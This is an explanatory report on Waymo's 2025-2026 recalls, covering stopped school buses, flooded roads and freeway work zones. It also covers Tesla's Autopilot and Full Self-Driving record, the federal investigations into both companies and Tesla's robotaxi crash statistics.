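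## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026: school buses, flooded roads and closed freeways

General Motors gave up on Cruise's taxis at the end of 2024, but Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept expanding. Its driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to a company statement in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

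Waymo filed at least four recalls between May 2025 and June 2026 and repaired several faults while its fleet kept driving. The first recall covered 1,212 cars. According to askhoma's *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They'll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*, it followed a federal investigation that cited at least seven incidents, including collisions with stationary roadway barriers. The three later recalls better show whether Waymo's repairs work, because similar incidents followed each repair.

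| Fault | Waymo's remedy | In place | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Software update | 17 November 2025 | More violations in Austin, the last known one on 25 March 2026 |
| Entering flooded roads | Limits on where and when cars drive | 20 April 2026 | A pause in Georgia and Texas in May, after cars entered flooded streets |
| Entering closed freeway sections in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions, then better handling of closures | After 20 April 2026 | Seven cars entered work zones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May |
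| Entering freeway work zones generally | Software update and operational changes | 29 June 2026 | Three cars entered a closed section of US 101 on 5 November |

### Why stopped cars set off again

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove across the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

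Waymo explained the cause in the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to stop the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would drive on to clear the path.

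The feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average, but together they produced the fault. The case resembles the hypothetical pedestrian detector that got better at handling umbrellas and worse at detecting wheelchair users, except that here a change to one component altered another's behaviour. Waymo did not say in the filing whether the new prediction method was learned, though such software usually is.

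Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case, also on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often than before, and they traced the cause. On 30 October a safety committee approved an urgent update outside the normal schedule. Waymo tested the update, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. It made cars prioritise staying still for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way, and changed other behaviour around buses. On 10 December Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

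Waymo therefore explained the fault well, at least for this mechanism, but had failed to predict it. The August release had passed whatever checks the company applies before software may drive unsupervised, and the fault appeared within about a week of wide use.

### The violations that continued in Austin

Most of the evidence about the repair comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a letter of 20 November 2025, the district listed 19 incidents since the start of the school year. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one incident a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

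The district also complained that five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had told it that the updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November and some or all of the cars involved may have been running the old software.

The later incidents matter more. The district had counted 20 incidents by early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB added another, from 25 March 2026, to its own investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Violations may have become less frequent after the update, but the numbers are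 small and the winter holidays fell in the middle of the period.

In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a test. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

Even a perfect result in that car park would have shown little. If the cars wrongly passed one stopped bus in 500, for example, a test of 100 encounters would have found no failures about 82 per cent of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). The fault Waymo had identified also depended on the car's predictions about other vehicles, and a car park has little of the traffic that leads to such predictions.

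Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo said in December it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that the cars' record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', based on what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis.

Austin's figures allow a rough check of Koopman's estimate. The city's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so perhaps 3,500 in the half of the school year up to mid-January. Waymo's 24 were about 0.7 per cent of those. Its cars probably made up a smaller share of the traffic that met the district's buses, since Waymo had only about 3,000 such cars in the whole country. That would mean they did worse than the average driver, as Koopman estimated, but it does not show that they were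 ten times worse. Most of the 24 came before the update was complete, so they do not directly contradict Waymo's claim about the new software.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon on school days until it had a better fix. Waymo refused. Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the online apps that track school buses to avoid them. Any of these measures would have protected the children without anyone having to understand the software. Under the district's plan, Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service each school day in Austin, which is a lot for a taxi company. Avoiding the buses should have reduced service far less.

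### The remote assistant who answered "No"

One of the January violations had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus.

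The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed, and nobody was hurt.

The software had correctly stopped the car and identified the right question before it received the wrong answer. Completely fixing the earlier software fault would not have prevented this violation, because a person more than a thousand miles away made the final decision by looking at pictures. Cruise's remote staff had also misjudged what they saw when they described the San Francisco crash as a minor collision.

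An assistant who wrongly says that the signals are off creates a much greater danger than one who wrongly says that they are on, because the car may then drive through a group of children rather than just hold up some traffic. Waymo could guard against the more dangerous mistake by requiring a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, or by keeping the car still for as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so it is unclear whether the assistant had a poor view, too little time or poor instructions.

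NHTSA had noticed this possible weakness before the incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter of 3 December 2025, it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria the software or an assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, has since reported on a Senate investigation that raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

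### NHTSA questions the repair

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the November 2025 update was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed.

The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the total confidential and that a query is not a finding. Knowing that most incidents came after the update also reveals little about the rate, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while nearly a year passed between then and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the following year, most would have come after the update even though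 the monthly rate had fallen by about four-fifths.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If this is complete, it is fairly good evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has a camera and the cars had been committing several violations a month. The evidence is weaker for cities such as Atlanta, where someone has to see the car and report it. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. Incidents can also go uncited. The first event in Waymo's own recall report led to no citation, and the company knew of it only through its monitoring. Waymo could make its claim much stronger by publishing what that monitoring has found since March.

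The behaviour is probably much rarer now than it was in the autumn of 2025. But a car still passed a school bus in late March 2026, four months after Waymo finished installing the first update. Either that update did not fully remove the fault, or the cars were also passing buses for other reasons, including the assistant's wrong answer.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The water swept it into a creek, according to askhoma.

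In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a lane that flooding may have made impassable. The software detected the water but responded with the wrong action, and the filing doesn't explain why. One possibility is that the software needs to be more certain about a hazard before stopping on a fast road, where stopping is itself dangerous, than on a quiet street. If so, it balanced two risks incorrectly, much as it had when it put clearing the way ahead of waiting for a school bus.

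On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It called this an interim remedy and applied it to all 3,791 affected vehicles. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing the remedy.

Restricting the operating conditions in this way means Waymo has to predict where floods will be instead of what a car will do at the edge of one. Heavy rain can flood an ordinary street within minutes, and a map of flood-prone places will not include every street that floods. In May, according to CBS News, Waymo paused service altogether in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests the first restrictions were too narrow.

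### Freeway work zones

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It described its first serious problem there in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and entered planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place measures including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

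A month later, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that on a ride that month, his car passed construction signs and lights and sped up, and police chased it before it left the highway.

The Phoenix measures appear to have dealt partly with planned closures, which a company can look up and mark on its maps. In the Bay Area the cars had to respond correctly to cones in front of them. Waymo attributed the cars' entries into construction zones there to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. With the first fault, the software recognises the zone but sends the car into it to avoid something it ranks as worse. Engineers would fix that by changing the priorities, whereas they would fix a failure to recognise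 the zone by improving perception. It is unclear from the filing which fault applied to which car.

Waymo stopped freeway rides the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. In an earlier version of the form, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, it said only that software improvements would follow. The July version describes them. The new software recognises freeway work zones better, ranks them higher against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also enabled remote assistants to do more for a car that had entered a work zone. It started updating the cars on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. On 29 July, Holt (2026) reported the return in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, so the general public may have had to wait longer than the filing suggests.

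On 5 November, just over four months after the first cars went back, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police on Interstate 280. The officers were running a "traffic break", in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them to clear the road ahead. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

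The June update had improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described the improvement as applying when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Nothing in the accounts of the traffic break on I-280 suggests that there was a construction zone there. If Waymo's description is exact, the improvement would not have applied to a patrol car on an open freeway, even though most people would regard obeying the police as a single skill.

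California's DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November. The order became public six days later. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). He added that incidents on 18 May had been followed by restrictions and corrective actions, and that the November incidents came after those measures.

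Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in every market. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody had been hurt on US 101. It has kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

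The DMV will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV had given no timetable by 18 November. Waymo has a strong reason to hurry, because freeways lead to airports. Koopman, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), regards airport trips as a huge part of the value the company could gain.

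### A child in Santa Monica and a power cut in San Francisco

Two other events are relevant to how Waymo's cars behave in unusual conditions, though neither involves a failed repair. In one, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road from between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, having left a 15 mph school zone about 40 feet earlier. It braked but still hit her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

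This is almost the scenario that Nolte and colleagues use to show why a planner must slow down before it is certain that anyone is there. The car was within the speed limit, and a human driver might have done no better. But in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with children about. The response after the collision was much better than Cruise's. The car stopped almost at once, and a remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb.

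In December 2025 a fire cut the power to part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand and that an emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and the same article garbles the question that the Austin car sent to remote assistance, so its figures are uncertain, but the type of failure is clear enough. Stopping may be a safe fallback for one car, but dozens of cars that stop at once can block the streets that fire engines need.

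### Ordinary debugging, or repairs that nobody can confirm?

This record can be read as the normal process of finding and fixing rare faults. The cars drive millions of miles a week and inevitably meet situations that nobody listed in advance. Waymo found the school-bus fault partly through its own monitoring, traced it within weeks and updated the fleet within eight weeks of the first known case. When it had no immediate fix, it withdrew cars from flood-prone roads and from freeways. According to its recall filing, none of the school-bus events it had linked to the fault led to a collision. The company also cites overall crash rates far below those of human drivers.

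Five human drivers, who aren't subject to recalls, passed that bus on East Oltorf Street. In a well-argued reply to Koopman, a reader wrote that most people break traffic rules every day, and that if automated cars prevent many deaths and injuries overall, it may be worth accepting that they do worse in a few rare situations.

This is a strong argument for allowing Waymo's cars on the road, but a less convincing defence of the repairs. The lack of injuries is partly luck, since a child is in the road only some of the time that a bus has its stop arm out. Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors for avoiding pedestrians kept working while its cars drove past buses, which does provide some protection. But in Santa Monica the car braked for a child who came out from behind a vehicle and still hit her, and a school bus can hide a child just as well.

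Koopman thinks the record gives reason to doubt Waymo when it says a problem is fixed. He counts two failed fixes for the school-bus problem, but he may be counting one fix twice, because the December recall only put on record the software that Waymo had installed in November. He makes a better argument about when the problem began. If the cars had always passed school buses, he writes, Waymo should have noticed earlier. If the behaviour was new, Waymo's tests missed it, and the millions of safe miles before it were driven by different software. Waymo's filing largely confirms the second possibility, at least for the fault it identified. The August release introduced the behaviour, so no number of earlier miles could have revealed it.

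Waymo's repairs seem to fall short because they remove causes, while the public and the regulators care about behaviour, which can have many causes. Engineers can find and completely fix software that gives too much priority to clearing the way, but the car may still pass stopped school buses for another reason, such as a tired or hurried assistant in Michigan. The same is true of freeways, where cars entered work zones past ramp signs in April and between cones in May. The public accounts do not explain what went wrong on US 101 in November, so it could be an old cause that survived the update or a new one.

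The freeway repair may have helped. Counting occasions is more useful than counting cars, because copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Cars entered work zones on three known dates in the five and a half weeks from 11 April to 18 May, and on one in the 19 weeks after the return began. If the cars drove about as much on freeways in both periods, and if no other incidents have stayed private, entries became several times rarer. But with so few occasions, Waymo could learn very little from the quiet months before November about whether the problem had gone.

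So the evidence favours a limited version of the second reading. Waymo can often find a fault and reduce it, but in November 2025 and again in June 2026 it put repaired software on the road without knowing what the repair covered beyond the cases that had prompted it. Whether that was reasonable depends on how much harm a recurrence could do, so the decision is easier to defend when an empty car might stall in a puddle than when a car might drive at speed towards a road crew.

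In its letter of December 2025, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, and why the software had made each decision. An investigator could use the first two answers to calculate a failure rate for each version, and the third to check whether the later incidents shared a cause.

A developer could also decide, before releasing a repair, how much evidence would show that it works. To be 95 per cent confident that cars fail at fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 varied encounters in a row without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A fleet of Waymo's size could probably record that many fairly quickly, with safety drivers in the cars until then. Freeway closures are much less common, and each crew sets out its cones a little differently, so Waymo would have to stage most of the different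 layouts itself.

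## Tesla, 2016 to 2026: from supervised driving to cars without a steering wheel

Waymo took the driver out of its cars in a few limited areas and then expanded. Tesla, the electric carmaker run by Elon Musk, instead sold driver assistance to ordinary customers for use on almost any road, and it has kept improving the software in the hope that nobody will need to supervise it.

Autopilot, which Tesla released in October 2015, steers and controls speed, mainly on highways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles junctions, traffic lights and city streets. Despite the name, FSD is level 2 driver assistance, and Tesla now sells it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". FSD had nearly 1.1 million paying customers at the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Customers Drive Over 8B Miles With FSD*. Tesla's taxi service, Robotaxi, mostly operates without anyone at the wheel. In September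 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab to the service, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals.

### Autopilot's early fatal crashes

In May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Model S drove under a trailer that was turning across the road. Tesla said neither Autopilot nor Brown had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Brown had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip. Autopilot had warned him 13 times that it could not sense his hands on the wheel, and he took 16 seconds on average to respond. Investigators' estimates of how long he had to see the trailer range from seven to about ten seconds.

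In March 2018 Walter Huang died in Mountain View, California, after Autopilot steered his Model X towards a concrete barrier at a freeway exit and sped up to 71 mph. He had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds but did not react, probably because he was playing a game on his phone.

The NTSB found in both cases that the driver had relied too much on Autopilot and that Tesla's design had let him do so. After Brown's death, the agency recommended that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. In 2020 it classified Tesla's response as unacceptable.

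### One network in place of separate parts

In those years Tesla's networks recognised lanes and vehicles, while rules written by programmers did much of the planning. Early in 2024 Tesla began sending customers version 12 of FSD. According to its release notes, a single end-to-end network for city driving, trained on millions of video clips, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

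Tesla trains the network on recordings from its customers' cars so that it steers and brakes much as good drivers did. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, explained the choice in October 2025. He argued that it is very hard to write rules for small trade-offs, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or go around it in an empty oncoming lane, and hard to decide in advance what perception software should pass to planning software.

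He acknowledged that a network can match recorded driving well and still drive badly. Tesla therefore also tests its driving network in a simulator, another trained network that generates what the cameras would see after each manoeuvre. This lets Tesla try many more situations than it could on the road. But a simulator trained on the same fleet's recordings may be least realistic in situations the fleet has rarely met, and those most need testing.

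Musk wants to solve the problem of rare situations with more data. In January 2026 he said that safe driving without supervision would need about 10 billion miles of training data, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026), an article on a Finnish investment site. FSD's total passed seven billion miles in December 2025 and eight billion in February 2026. Tesla began carrying passengers without a monitor in late January, before the total reached Musk's figure. This suggests that the figure was more of a guess than a condition for release, though his statement and the launch may be consistent, since the taxis covered only a small area.

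When Tesla replaced separate parts with a single end-to-end network, it lost some ways of inspecting the software. Engineers can test a separate planner by giving it a perfect list of objects. If it still makes a bad decision, the fault is in the planner. After the Tempe crash, investigators could read the label and predicted path that Uber's software had assigned to Herzberg at each moment. If an end-to-end car runs a red light, the network may have missed the light, matched it to the wrong lane, or learned from drivers who roll through late. The steering and braking would be the same in each case, so they don't show which fault occurred.

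Elluswamy has pointed out that the network can also produce readable outputs, such as a map of the occupied space around the car. But a network could mark a traffic light as red in its readable output and still drive the car through the light. Engineers can test for this by altering a recorded image and checking whether the output and the driving change together, but they have to test each case separately.

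Repairs are also harder to confine to the fault being fixed. Uber could delete the rule that discarded an object's history, whereas Tesla has to add examples and retrain, which may change how the car behaves in other situations. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports that version 15 has roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier versions, so their safety record may be a poor guide to how safe version 15 is.

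Testing from the outside matters more when the system can't be inspected. Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of its evidence for approval in Europe, describes more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities. Each test was one encounter with a feature such as a traffic light, roundabout or crosswalk. Tesla reports no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99 per cent. The testing is substantial, but a 1 per cent failure rate would mean about 2,300 failed encounters, so the report of no safety-critical events depends heavily on which failures Tesla counts as safety-critical. Repeated drives along fixed routes also reveal more about performance at those junctions than at others.

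### Drivers who stop watching

FSD customers must still watch the road, so automation complacency, which Uber did too little to counter in its test drivers, can cancel out improvements in the software. Suppose an assistance system makes a dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles and its driver, who has learned to expect mistakes, catches 99 in 100. The car crashes once in 500,000 miles. If the maker improved the software until it made such a mistake only every 50,000 miles, many drivers would go years without seeing one. If they became so inattentive that they caught only 80 in 100, the car would crash once in 250,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though the software made a tenth as many dangerous mistakes.

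These figures are invented, but psychologists have measured the decline in attention since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why radar operators missed signals, had people watch a pointer move in regular steps around a blank clock face for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25 per cent after that. The percentages may not apply to drivers, because a road is more interesting than a blank clock face, but Mackworth's volunteers also saw many double steps in a session and had no phone to distract them.

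Tesla monitors its drivers to counter this. Since 2024 the main monitor has been a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes, according to the technology site Digital Trends. Tesla's manual says that the monitoring does not activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep, at about 100 km/h in British Columbia with two children in the car. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers. Videos can't establish how common this is, but the monitor clearly misses some sleeping drivers.

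Musk has also weakened the instruction to pay attention. When someone asked him in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state.

Tesla's best reply is that cars using FSD crash less often even with imperfect drivers. In February 2026 it claimed that they drove 5.3 million miles per major collision, against a US average of 660,000. If the comparison were fair, this eightfold difference would mean that FSD's benefit outweighed the harm from inattention. But Tesla warns that it and the government collect crash data differently, and that it had to make assumptions about unreported crashes. Customers also choose when to switch FSD on, and they prevent some of its crashes. The figure therefore measures the driver and software together, and doesn't show how often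 the software would crash without a driver.

Tesla's crash record may be getting worse. In the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in Teslas using driver assistance between January and September 2026. This was roughly 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. This may be partly because people now use FSD more in cities, which made up 42 per cent of its miles in October 2026, up from 36 per cent in November 2025.

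### The recall, the verdict and the crash at Fairfield

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, most of them marked by lights, flares or cones. The investigation led to the recall of 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall. Its update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver, and let the car suspend Autopilot's steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

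Four months later, NHTSA opened a recall query because updated cars had crashed and its own tests of them had raised doubts. As Digital Trends points out, a high completion rate for a wireless update shows only that the cars received it. To show that this repair worked, Tesla would need evidence that drivers looked at the road more afterwards.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, the jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive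 damages against Tesla.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). McGee was reckless, but that does not settle whether Tesla's safeguards were good enough, because a maker of driver assistance should expect drivers to look away for a few seconds.

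Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where police were dealing with an earlier fatal crash. It passed cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on.

The only evidence that FSD was on is his statement, and a driver in his position has a reason to blame the car. The car's logs could show whether it was on. If he was telling the truth, the software failed to respond to a closed road and the monitor failed to detect a sleeping driver. Otherwise, the crash is not evidence about FSD.

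### Driving with cameras alone

Waymo's cars use lidar and detailed maps as well as cameras. Tesla began removing radar from new cars in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's two reasons. He said that Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar added more noise than information, and that cameras and neural networks should be enough because humans drive with eyes and a brain. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car Tesla sells, and each car can then collect data.

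The first reason has some merit, because the software must decide which sensor to rely on when two disagree, and a false radar echo can make a car brake unnecessarily. The comparison with humans is weaker. People also drive badly in fog and low sun, and the safer ones slow down because they know they cannot see. A car with only cameras also needs to detect when it cannot see.

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's software detects when its cameras are impaired and warns the driver in time. It has reviewed nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras. The software either did not detect the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. In each case, the software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the detection software after the fatal crash, but according to further analysis, the update would have made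 a difference in only three of the nine. NHTSA also suspects that there were more such crashes, because gaps in how Tesla labels its data prevented them from being identified consistently.

In July 2026 NHTSA asked for records about an internal Tesla document on radar, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). The records might show whether Tesla's engineers had predicted the weakness. 凤凰网 also reports that engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk later conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone.

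In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into traffic violations such as running red lights and entering the wrong lane. It was then reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that Tesla had neither fixed nor acknowledged the problem.

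| Federal inquiry | Opened | Vehicles | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | April 2024 | 2.03 million recalled | No published outcome |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026, often the last step before a recall |
| FSD and traffic violations | October 2025 | 2.88 million | Preliminary evaluation, with no announced upgrade or closure |
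| Cybercab certification | September 2026 | About 1,000 | Tesla has answered NHTSA's questions, but not publicly |

### Taking the monitor out of the car

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, using Model Y cars with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Within weeks NHTSA was asking about videos of the cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers have one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

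These rates are not strictly comparable. Companies must report slight contacts that a private driver might never mention, and other people caused some of the crashes. But the monitors presumably prevented some crashes. Jacobs adds in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that Tesla had redacted so much of its reports that outsiders could not tell how much the software was to blame.

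Tesla then began offering rides without a monitor, starting in Austin in late January 2026 and in Dallas and Houston in April, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). By July customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, but only 380,000 of them without a monitor, as The Standard reported in *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. By September nearly all rides had no monitor, except in the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's rules still required one.

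The public crash record gave little reason to think that the monitors had become unnecessary. Tesla knew much more than the public, since it could count how often the monitors had intervened and simulate what would have happened if they hadn't. Publishing those results would have made a much better case for removing the monitors than the crash reports did.

Some human control remained after the monitors left. Tesla allows remote operators to drive its taxis, while remote staff at other companies usually only advise the software. Remote driving may help free a stuck car, but it adds the risks of a person driving through a video link.

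### The record of 3.11 million miles

Tesla now publishes a safety report for its driverless taxis. The report covers 3.11 million miles driven in six cities from 22 January to 18 October 2026, about two-thirds of them in Austin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. Tesla claims that nobody was injured, no airbag deployed, and no car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 crashes with injuries, 4.1 with airbag deployments, and slightly more than 0.5 with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

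If the airbag estimate is right, average drivers would have covered this distance without a deployment only about 1.7 per cent of the time (e⁻⁴·¹ ≈ 0.017), which would be real evidence in Tesla's favour. The zero for pedestrians and cyclists is much weaker evidence, because average drivers would also have recorded zero more than half the time.

The airbag result depends on whether Tesla's estimate fits the roads its taxis use. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which summarises an analysis by the electric-car site Electrek, reports that the taxis drive mainly in limited areas, at low speeds and away from highways. In 43 crash reports, the highest speed was 29 mph and the median was 1 mph. If this driving is half as likely to trigger an airbag as the driving behind Tesla's estimate, average drivers would have had no airbag deployments about 13 per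 cent of the time (e⁻²·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.13).

The low speeds also partly support Tesla. A median of 1 mph suggests that many taxis were stopped or barely moving, and in some cases another vehicle hit them. Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that in July Elluswamy described the first 380,000 driverless miles as having "zero notable incidents". The Cybercab's first four driverless crashes fit that description fairly well. A pickup rear-ended one Cybercab, another vehicle reversed into one, one drove into a flooded pothole, and one drove over a kerb at up to 3 mph. But the last two were software mistakes, and a car that fails to recognise a kerb at walking pace might do more damage at 40 mph.

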